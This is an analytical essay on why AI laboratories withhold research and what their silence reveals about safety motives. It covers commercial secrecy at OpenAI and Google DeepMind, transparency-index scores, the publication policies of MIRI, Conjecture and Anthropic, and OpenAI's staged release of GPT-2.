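### When a laboratory withholds everything

So far the laboratory has decided project by project whether to publish. Suppose it ran 200 projects, published 100 with harmless results, and stayed silent about the other 100, 10 of which had dangerous results. An outsider who hadn't checked whether a particular project was published would put the chance of a dangerous result at 5%. Finding no publication would double this to 10%. A rival could use the same inference to search for the dangerous idea, for example by noticing that a productive team had stopped publishing on one topic.

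If the laboratory withholds all 200 projects, the chance that any one of them contains a dangerous finding stays at 5%, so an outsider learns nothing about a project from the laboratory's silence on it. This protects a dangerous finding, because the laboratory treats it like everything else.

It also conceals failure. The 40 projects without a result and the 15 with unwelcome ones are now hidden among 200 projects instead of 100, so a donor can't tell whether the year was productive. A laboratory that discovered a fault in its methods could give the same excuse for silence as one that discovered something hazardous.

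*Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) gives a general model of such rules. A sender chooses a rule before learning the facts, and outsiders see both the rule and what the sender then does. Under any rule, outsiders' beliefs after seeing the act average out to their initial belief. When the sender decides project by project, the outsider's estimate is 10% for half the projects and zero for the other half, an average of 5%. A rule that requires the same act in every case keeps the estimate at 5% for every project.

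Their main example is an organisation that handles complaints confidentially and can dismiss or remedy each one. Donors may punish it for dismissing valid complaints, but a remedy costs it more than the punishment. So if it can't commit in advance to remedying complaints, it dismisses them all, and donors learn nothing from a dismissal. If it can commit in advance, and valid complaints are neither too common nor too rare, it gains by promising to remedy some of them. Dismissals then become more believable, and donors stop punishing them.

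An AI laboratory could use the same approach by promising to disclose certain kinds of bad news. Suppose it decided project by project, as in the table, but had promised to report every failed project and every unwelcome result. It would then stay silent about 45 projects, and the chance that any one of them had produced a dangerous result would be 10 in 45, or 22%. This is better than proof of existence achieved, although outsiders would need a way to check that the laboratory kept its promise.

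A default rule such as MIRI's is looser than a total ban because it allows exceptions. If the laboratory with 200 projects released 50 of its harmless results, the chance that any remaining project had produced a dangerous result would rise to 10 in 150, about 7%. The more the exceptions depend on what a result contains, the closer the default comes to deciding case by case. A laboratory that released all its successes and cited the rule for everything else would in practice be withholding selectively.

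As long as exceptions are rare, outsiders can interpret little except the decision to adopt the rule. A laboratory that expects strong, publishable results gives up a lot of credit by adopting it, while one that expects few gives up little and gains an explanation for its thin record. The decision is therefore better evidence of a safety orientation when the laboratory had been publishing good work. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr's sender commits before it knows the facts, but a laboratory might adopt secrecy just after a disappointing year, and could be doing so because of it.

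### Announced and unannounced withholding

A developer can also tell the public that it is withholding something, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. The announcement is itself a voluntary disclosure. It alerts rivals that something worth having may exist, and it lets the developer explain why it is withholding. Citing danger is informative only if developers who withhold for other reasons are less likely to cite it.

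Outsiders may be able to confirm that 60 of the silent projects have a result. If the laboratory then announces that it is withholding all 10 dangerous results for safety, and makes the same claim about 10 of the other 50, half of its announcements are true. If it makes the claim about all 50, the chance that an announced result is dangerous is 17%, which outsiders could already work out from knowing that the result exists. If outsiders can't confirm that a result exists, the laboratory could also make the claim about the 40 empty projects, which would bring the chance back to 10%.

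A sceptical outsider should read a vague announcement as Grossman's buyers read a vague label. If a laboratory says only that it has withheld "a significant advance", when it could safely and easily have supplied a date, a test score or an outside witness, the outsider should assume the least that the phrase could truthfully mean. The inference is weaker when the missing detail would itself be hazardous, and the laboratory will usually know better than the outsider whether that is so.

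A developer gets no public credit for withholding work while outsiders don't know about it, so a wish to look responsible at the time can't explain the decision. A developer indifferent to safety would withhold quietly only for reasons such as trade secrecy or embarrassment. If outsiders later learn of a quiet decision and can rule those reasons out, it should be stronger evidence of safety orientation than a decision the developer publicized at the time. But they will often learn of it from the developer, which may have planned all along to reveal its restraint later and get credit for it.

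## Commercial secrecy and the suppression of unwelcome findings

The more often laboratories withhold research for other reasons, the less an outsider should believe that a particular laboratory did so for safety. Of the four causes of withholding, trade secrecy and unwelcome results have the clearest public evidence. Companies sometimes admit to protecting trade secrets, and departing staff sometimes allege that unwelcome results were suppressed.

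### GPT-4 and its two reasons

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict text and then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, including the model's size, and of the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" but did not say which reason applied to which detail.

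Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in interviews that week. He told Fortune (2023) that the main reason for the secrecy was competition, since OpenAI didn't want rivals to copy its work quickly. Safety would become an important reason later, he said, once models could easily do great harm. He told The Verge that both reasons were "self evident", according to an excerpt on downes.ca. He also called OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake because AI would one day be extremely powerful. "Flat out, we were wrong," he said, as quoted in a second Fortune article (2023).

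By Sutskever's account, competition was probably reason enough for OpenAI to withhold the details of GPT-4. In the earlier model of two types of developer, suppose that publishing the details would have gained OpenAI 20 in scientific credit but lost it 60 by helping rivals. Withholding them then has a c of minus 40, so a developer indifferent to safety would withhold them even if nobody gave it credit for caution. Sutskever may have been sincerely worried about later models, but OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's details is not evidence that he was.

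OpenAI also planned to share further details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. A developer worried only about rivals could have made the same offer, as long as the advisers kept the details confidential.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher who could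 not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI later built GPT-4 on it.

A six-month embargo suits commercial secrecy better than safety. It gives a company a useful lead over its competitors, but a dangerous method will usually still be dangerous when the embargo ends, unless somebody has used the time to prepare defences.

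The scientists also made a more serious allegation about work that would not have helped a rival build anything. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said that DeepMind had held back research in which Google's own models performed worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Holding back the unfavourable comparisons would be suppression if the scientists are right about the reason. But laboratories also reject weak papers, and a disappointed author is not always the best judge of why a paper was held back. The decision to hold back the work on OpenAI's models is harder to interpret, because a delay could have given OpenAI time to fix security flaws.

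The rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. In August, Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers and engineers work. DeepMind was adding about two people in these roles for every one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers noted that the change coincided with the tighter rules and suggested that the rules had weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The link is uncertain, since a quarter of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, which generally doesn't publish its capabilities research either. If Zeki is right, though, secrecy can lose a company recruits even when its reasons are commercial, so outsiders should not treat such losses as a sign of concern for safety.

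### Economic research at OpenAI

In late 2025, WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

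OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, and defended the team's work as rigorous analysis that helps the public see where benefits are emerging and where disruption might follow. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI is also the leading actor putting AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes" (quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Kwon may have meant that the company should offer remedies when it reports bad news, but a researcher whose paper was waiting for approval could reasonably have taken him to mean that unwelcome findings should be held back until the company had remedies to offer.

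Similar disputes had arisen at OpenAI before. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, was among the people there who had faced problems over research they wanted to publish. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company. That paper was CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, the report on costly signals discussed earlier.

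Forecasts of job losses are unwelcome to a company that sells AI, but publishing them hardly poses the kind of danger that publishing a method for cyberattacks might. If OpenAI did withhold such forecasts, safety would be a poor explanation.

### How much developers disclose

Three disputes that reached the press cannot show how common these motives are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better evidence because its researchers ask every developer the same questions. Its third edition, published in December 2025, was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026.

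*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a company's main model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the results.

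Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a mean score of 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall from 2024 exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators as they were, made many others stricter, and added four companies with low scores. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 averaged about 49 in 2025. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training in the 2024 index but not in the 2025 one. Only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting one.

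Among developers known for their statements about safety, Anthropic came fourth with 46, down 5 points. Google came fifth with 41, down 6, and OpenAI seventh with 35, down 14. Google also published the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

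The topic scores are more useful here than the totals. The last three columns show the share of each topic's indicators that a company satisfied.

| Company | Total score | Training compute | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
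| Mean of all 13 | 41 | 26% | 32% | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more than average about risks and safeguards, and the French developer Mistral disclosed very little, but all three scored zero for disclosure about compute. Thirteen companies are too few for a reliable estimate, but silence about compute seems to be almost no evidence for or against a company's safety orientation. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat compute as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data.

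Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some information. That may be right for some indicators, but it seems unlikely to apply to all of them. For example, none of the 13 companies disclosed how much its model's test data overlapped with its training data. This information would be of little use to an attacker, but it might show that a model scored well partly because it had already seen the questions.

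IBM's full marks for compute show that disclosure is possible, but IBM probably had less to protect, since it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. Developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. Those models are also likely to be the most valuable and the most hazardous, so either commercial secrecy or safety concerns could explain the pattern.

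Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that, among the models Stanford's 2026 AI Index tracked in 2025, the most common form of release was access through the developer's own computers. Few developers published their training code, so a developer that withholds its code and cites safety is doing what most developers do.

### Safety as a loophole

If safety becomes an accepted reason for withholding research, people can also cite it when their real reasons are different. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which followed two workshops held with the Partnership on AI, warned of this while arguing for stricter norms. Suppose a researcher finds a serious risk in an AI model, and the publisher has ties to people with a stake in that model. The publisher could describe the finding as too dangerous to release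 in full, giving the stakeholders what the institute called "something of a loophole" for suppressing it without being liable for censorship.

The institute also feared that reviewers would exaggerate the dangers of work by researchers from marginalized groups. And if outsiders never learned what was wrong with a system, they might build a similar one without proper controls.

The institute was thinking mainly of journals and conferences, where the publisher usually doesn't own the model. A company that reviews its own researchers' papers is both publisher and owner, so it always has a conflict of interest. The institute suggested that publishers keep a public list of the papers they reject, with reasons. A company could do something similar, though it would have to describe dangerous work vaguely enough not to help anyone repeat it.

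None of the three disputes is a clear example of the loophole. OpenAI openly cited competition in the case of GPT-4, and the Financial Times' account of DeepMind's rules is mostly about commercial advantage. In the dispute over economic research, OpenAI denied that it had become reluctant to publish. But the disputes do suggest that developers have strong reasons to withhold research even when it poses no danger. A developer that cites only safety may have the same reasons, and it may also restrict a release because it lacks computing power.

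### Telling mixed motives apart

A company that withholds its work because it fears both its rivals and misuse is not being hypocritical when it cites safety, and the public is no less protected because the company also profits. But donors and employees want to know what the company will do when safety and profit conflict, and they can't learn this from a case in which both favour secrecy.

They can learn more from results that a developer would handle differently depending on its motive. For each motive, the table shows what a developer would do if it had only that one.

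| Result | Preventing harm | Keeping an edge over rivals | Protecting its reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train powerful models | Withhold | Withhold | Publish |
| A safety method that would improve rivals' products | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| A test showing that its own model is unsafe | Publish, without hazardous details | No reason to withhold | Withhold |
| A hazardous finding with no commercial value | Withhold | No reason to withhold | Withhold if publishing would look reckless |

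The details of GPT-4 belong mostly in the first row, where safety and competition recommend the same thing.

One observable difference is whether a developer publishes its safety research but withholds its capabilities research. Anthropic's stated policy follows this pattern, and its Index scores for risks and compute are at least consistent with it. But a company interested only in profit would also publish safety work that was useless to competitors and made it look responsible. The second row of the table is therefore a better test. RLHF is the kind of method to watch, because it makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell.

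Another sign is whether the developer releases unflattering results. This is harder to fake because reporting a model's risks can expose a company to lawsuits, as Wan and colleagues point out. Only four of the 13 companies in the Index tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of them, which counts in their favour. But if the allegations about OpenAI's economic research are true, a company can be candid about its models' risks without being candid about its other research.

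Companies can also choose which unflattering results to publish. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, so readers of the other companies' reports can't easily tell whether a mildly embarrassing result was the worst one the company found. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed that researchers publish the results they expect before they begin a project. If a laboratory did this for its safety tests, outsiders would at least know which results to ask for if the laboratory left them out.

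## Keeping research internal by default: MIRI's 2018 policy

On Thanksgiving Day 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal. Computer scientists routinely post their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings. MIRI had nothing to sell, so trade secrecy is a poor explanation for its policy, though it probably explains much of the silence at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a research group might also stop publishing because writing papers takes time or because it has few results to write up.

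### What the rule covered

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the post announcing the rule, which several colleagues helped write. MIRI would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. It named no reviewers and set no deadline for reconsidering a result, so outsiders didn't know when to expect a decision.

The rule mattered most for a line of research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a model's numbers, and it is hard to understand what the finished model is doing. MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. Its researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI described these aims publicly but withheld the technical details.

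An older programme called Agent Foundations continued in parallel. It studies, mostly with mathematics, how a system can reason about a world that contains it. Much of this work stayed public. The newsletter that announced the new rule (MIRI, 2018) also announced a set of exercises for people who wanted to join the programme and the full version of "Embedded Agency", a series of posts introducing it.

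From the start, the rule also covered research outside the new work. MIRI explained in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that most of its other work was also nondisclosed by default, and that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Outsiders therefore couldn't judge the unpublished research by reading what MIRI published.

### Five reasons for one rule

MIRI gave five reasons for the rule. For each reason, the last column of the table covers whether a research group indifferent to safety could have had it too.

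| MIRI's reason | What it concerns | Open to an indifferent group? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI is in a hurry to reduce the risk of catastrophe | Speed | Yes, if it is in a hurry for some other purpose |
| Half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders | Low value of publishing | Yes |
| Researchers advance faster when they don't have to explain and justify their work to a wide audience | Speed | Yes |
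| Alignment insights might lead to capabilities insights, and researchers think more freely without this worry | Danger and speed | No |
| Researchers can share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers later, before publication | Danger and speed | No |

The argument from danger rests on the earlier analogies to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic can guarantee that if a number is between 4 and 9, its square root is between 2 and 3. MIRI thought that if its insights offered only this kind of guarantee, it should spread them as widely as possible so that the people building powerful AI would adopt them. If they were more like probability theory, they might help others build powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. Since it could take five or ten years to see where an idea led, MIRI argued for potentially very long delays in publishing.

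The argument also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. If existing methods were about to produce it, a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research, so publishing would be less dangerous. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI was close. His case for caution is coherent but speculative, and he did not describe any particular result as dangerous.

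Some evidence suggests that MIRI had this worry before it adopted the rule. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled in the same post that MIRI had "paranoidly" tried to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and she noted that it involved no practical engineering. A group that only wanted to look responsible would probably have chosen to show caution about work that seemed more dangerous.

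Soares also argued that keeping research internal would help MIRI work faster. He compared its current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but recorded it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams that others had to decipher. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same understanding in a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably wait for the equations, and Soares thought outsiders could likewise wait until MIRI's ideas were clearer. He added that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret at first because it helps them focus.

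One of Soares's footnotes shows how this could leave a result unpublished even if publishing it posed no danger. He wrote that he had solved the original version of a problem from the public Agent Foundations agenda. A paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because he was no longer spending much time writing papers.

MIRI argued that worrying about dangerous ideas slowed its researchers' thinking. They reported flinching from new ideas when they had not yet considered how someone might use them to build more powerful AI. When MIRI held retreats or set aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a lengthy process, the researchers said they could think more freely and that their brainstorming went further. The policy was meant to extend this freedom to their ordinary work. MIRI's only evidence was these self-reports.

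### What a nonprofit with no product gave up

MIRI expected the rule to have substantial costs:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less feedback and fewer ideas from visitors and outside scientists.
- Raising money would be harder.
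- Keeping secrets would take some administration and strain relations with other people.

MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to hiring and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. It expected to face the policy's other drawbacks in full, but still thought the policy would bring "a significant net speed-up to our research progress".

The policy slows outsiders' progress, which is a real drawback, but it falls on them rather than on MIRI. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong that linked to the announcement, one reader planning a dissertation on related problems wrote that it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's hidden insights, though he still thought the policy might be beneficial. His wasted effort would not be evidence of MIRI's motives, because a group indifferent to safety could impose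 it on him just as easily.

Under the earlier model of two types of developer, the losses that MIRI did accept may not show that it was unusually cautious. Suppose the rule makes a small research group lose 30 in recruits, donations and feedback, but saves it time worth 40. Then c, the net loss from withholding, is minus 10, and the group would adopt the rule even if nobody admired it for doing so. A university group whose members need publications to find jobs might lose 60 and save only 10. Its c is 50, so it would go on publishing unless a reputation for caution was worth at least that much. With these invented numbers, the rule distinguishes MIRI from academics who care about their careers, but not from single-minded researchers who want to be left alone with their own ideas, or from a group that has little to publish.

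The rule is therefore weak evidence of sacrifice, because MIRI expected it to speed up the work. It may still be stronger evidence of safety orientation, if a group indifferent to safety would have gained less from the same rule. Only researchers who worry about dangerous ideas can benefit from being freed of that worry. MIRI seems to have thought this benefit larger than that of better focus, since it suspected that its researchers had been avoiding most of the deep ideas they were looking for, and it did not consider better focus a major reason on its own. If that is right, an indifferent group would have gained much less than MIRI did. But outsiders have to take the researchers' word for this benefit, and an indifferent group could claim it too.

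The timing is evidence against this. MIRI wrote that these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it relied less on outreach, and money was less of a constraint. It had apparently worried about capabilities for some time before it adopted the policy, and acted on that worry more fully once the drawbacks had shrunk.

An outsider might also suspect that MIRI was hiding a lack of progress, though this was less plausible in 2018 than it later became. MIRI had a public record that included logical induction and several theories of rational choice, and Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the new research to fail soon. Publishing promising work would presumably have earned MIRI some credit, but only its own staff could confirm that the work was promising.

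In the same post, MIRI recommended three other alignment teams, at UC Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind. If Axios was right that MIRI was the first to adopt such a policy, none of these teams had a comparable rule. So a group's decision to keep publishing did not mean it was indifferent to safety.

MIRI's earlier history may be better evidence of its motives, because an organisation gives up more when it abandons its founding purpose as dangerous than when it stops writing papers. According to a strategy statement from MIRI (2024), its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

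### How the hidden research turned out

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's policy was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. Most of the data that followed came from MIRI.

MIRI's later hiring and funding show little sign of the predicted difficulties. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire around ten researchers in two years. MIRI (2019) reported in a fundraising post that it had added eight and that a ninth would start in February. But nearly half of those two years came before the announcement, so the total is weak evidence of how the rule affected recruitment. In 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million by December, more than two thirds of it from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. It might have raised more without the rule, and a large donor like Open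 Philanthropy can ask questions that many small donors can't.

These results do not change what MIRI's decision revealed about its motives in 2018, because the sacrifices it expected to make are better evidence of those motives than the ones it actually made.

The expected speed-up is more doubtful. In December 2019, MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

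Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the field, or flaws in the underlying theory. Secrecy could have contributed to poor execution or flawed theory, since outside critics sometimes notice mistakes that colleagues miss. It could also have helped MIRI discover sooner that the approach didn't work. Without an open version of the project for comparison, outsiders can't tell which effect secrecy had, and MIRI's staff could only guess.

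MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) presented the institute's lack of progress as its biggest update of the year. An organisation using secrecy to protect its reputation would have had good reason to obscure this failure, so the disclosure makes it less likely that MIRI adopted the rule to hide bad news. However, after three years without visible results, MIRI would have had to tell its supporters something.

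MIRI appears never to have released the theory, software or experiments from the 2017 programme, or a technical account of what went wrong. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried. MIRI did publish other research in 2020, including Cartesian frames, a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses may be true.

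Several of MIRI's original reasons for not publishing became weaker once the programme failed. Its leaders no longer needed to protect their focus on it, and they had less reason to wait for the ideas to become clear once they had stopped working on them. The worry about capabilities could remain, because an idea that fails to make AI safe may still help make it more powerful. But writing up abandoned work also takes time, so an outsider can't infer that any of the material is dangerous from the fact that it remains unpublished.

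By 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research, after giving the 2017 programme only small-scale support in 2021 and 2022. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. According to the MIRI strategy statement, the institute also planned to expand its research team to communicate its results better, whereas the 2018 announcement had made explaining the work a secondary priority.

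In the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a reader asked for a list of recent projects, with at least the hours spent on any that were too dangerous to describe. An employee, giving his own opinion, replied that MIRI had closed its research by default for fear of speeding up progress towards superhuman AI, but that this was not why it didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and budgets. He said MIRI wanted the flexibility to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively. So even at an organisation with a sincere policy of withholding dangerous research, some information went unpublished for other reasons.

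### Conjecture's grades of secrecy

Conjecture, an AI alignment startup, published a more detailed rule, its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, in July 2022. The policy addresses information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. The company sorts its projects into secret, private and public. Only people on a written list may know about secret projects, only named groups (such as the whole company or another laboratory) may know about private ones, and anyone may know about public ones.

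Conjecture explained the lists by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. By the same calculation, a list of five people would raise it to 77%. MIRI had hoped that its researchers would talk more freely with one another in private, but Conjecture limited what its own staff could tell one another. It acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity and that sharing ideas makes people better at alignment research. Its rule therefore seems to sacrifice more speed than MIRI expected to.

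Under Conjecture's policy, any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. An employee can also ask for secrecy, and the manager who coordinates the policy has to justify a refusal. Before a private project becomes public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy. Employees who deliberately leak a secret, including senior managers, lose their jobs.

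Conjecture limited the policy to AGI capabilities and excluded risks to its own reputation, which makes it harder for a manager to cite the policy when suppressing an embarrassing result. These limits do much less to rule out commercial motives, because all five of Conjecture's examples of dangerous information concern faster ways to train neural networks, which almost any AI company would want to keep from its rivals. The examples even include the fact that Conjecture is interested in using a published technique to speed up training.

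Conjecture needs the outside reviewers' approval to publish a project but not to keep one secret. The reviewers can therefore prevent careless publication, but they have no say when the company prefers not to share a harmless result.

### Anthropic's rule and the difference a category makes

Under its shorter 2023 rule, Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research but aims to release a steady stream of safety research. Capabilities research can include important science. Several of Anthropic's founders had earlier helped develop scaling laws, which show that AI systems improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Under this rule, a comparable discovery would probably stay inside the company.

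| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays internal | Most results | Projects that might advance capabilities | Capabilities research, generally |
| What a release requires | An explicit decision, usually for a specific safety benefit | Consent of the project's members and most of the outside reviewers | No stated condition |
| Main innocent or selfish alternative to danger | Saving time, or having few results | Trade secrecy | Trade secrecy |

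MIRI withheld research by default, while Conjecture and Anthropic chose what to withhold by subject. This makes their silence ambiguous in different ways. When MIRI published nothing about a project, outsiders had little reason to suspect a trade secret, but the project might well have had no results. Anthropic sells its models, so outsiders can tell that its capabilities research succeeds without reading a paper. But a company indifferent to safety would also hide that research, for the same reason that OpenAI hid the details of GPT-4.

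The part of Anthropic's rule that covers capabilities research is therefore weak evidence of a safety orientation. The better test, as with RLHF, is whether Anthropic publishes safety methods that would also improve its rivals' products. MIRI's blanket rule offered fewer chances to apply this test, because even a useful safety method would stay internal unless MIRI decided to release it.

A rule that withholds research based on its subject also helps rivals guess which of a laboratory's unpublished projects improve capabilities. Conjecture tried to limit this by hiding how many secret projects it had, even from most of its employees. It still expected staff to admit, if asked directly, that they were following a secrecy policy.

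The three rules also differ in how an outsider could tell if the organisation broke them. If Conjecture published a faster training method without consulting its reviewers, the reviewers could say so, and Conjecture wrote "shame on us if we break this principle". Anthropic's word "generally" allows for some capabilities papers, so a single one would prove little, though a steady flow would be hard to explain. MIRI could hardly break its rule in public, because the rule allowed it to withhold anything by default and publish anything it explicitly decided to release.

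## Releasing a model in stages: GPT-2 in 2019

Unlike MIRI's rule, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 a few months later gave outsiders something to check. OpenAI held back a single model, released a small version of it to the public on the first day, and released the full version for anyone to download nine months later. Many researchers still dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt.

### From the smallest version to the full model

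OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any passage in a similar style. OpenAI reported that only about half the model's samples were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. But the company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam or abusive posts in bulk.

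OpenAI called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker before the public, as *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains. The comparison is loose because no patch can stop readers from believing false text.

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not say it would ever release the full model. In May, it announced its plan to release GPT-2 in stages.

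| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a basic detection method |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release so far, a standard contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A more accurate detector |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

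Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much people wanted the models for beneficial uses. It concluded that many other groups could already train a model about as capable as the one it was releasing.

By August, four research institutions had access to the full model. Cornell University studied whether readers believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect the model's output after the model was trained further. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the release, describes a contract that let the company block a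 partner's publication on safety grounds. The partners' findings are therefore slightly weaker evidence than fully independent work, because outsiders might never hear of a result that OpenAI blocked.

### What the reviews found

Readers found GPT-2's writing fairly convincing. In one group the Cornell researchers surveyed, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model.

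The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI also watched for misuse and saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. If there was in fact no misuse, that could mean either that the staged release had worked or that the model had never been very dangerous.

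Detection was the least reassuring result. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 come from a language model, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It would catch 9,500 of the generated posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so only 16% of the posts it flagged would be generated, compared with 91% at 99.9% accuracy.

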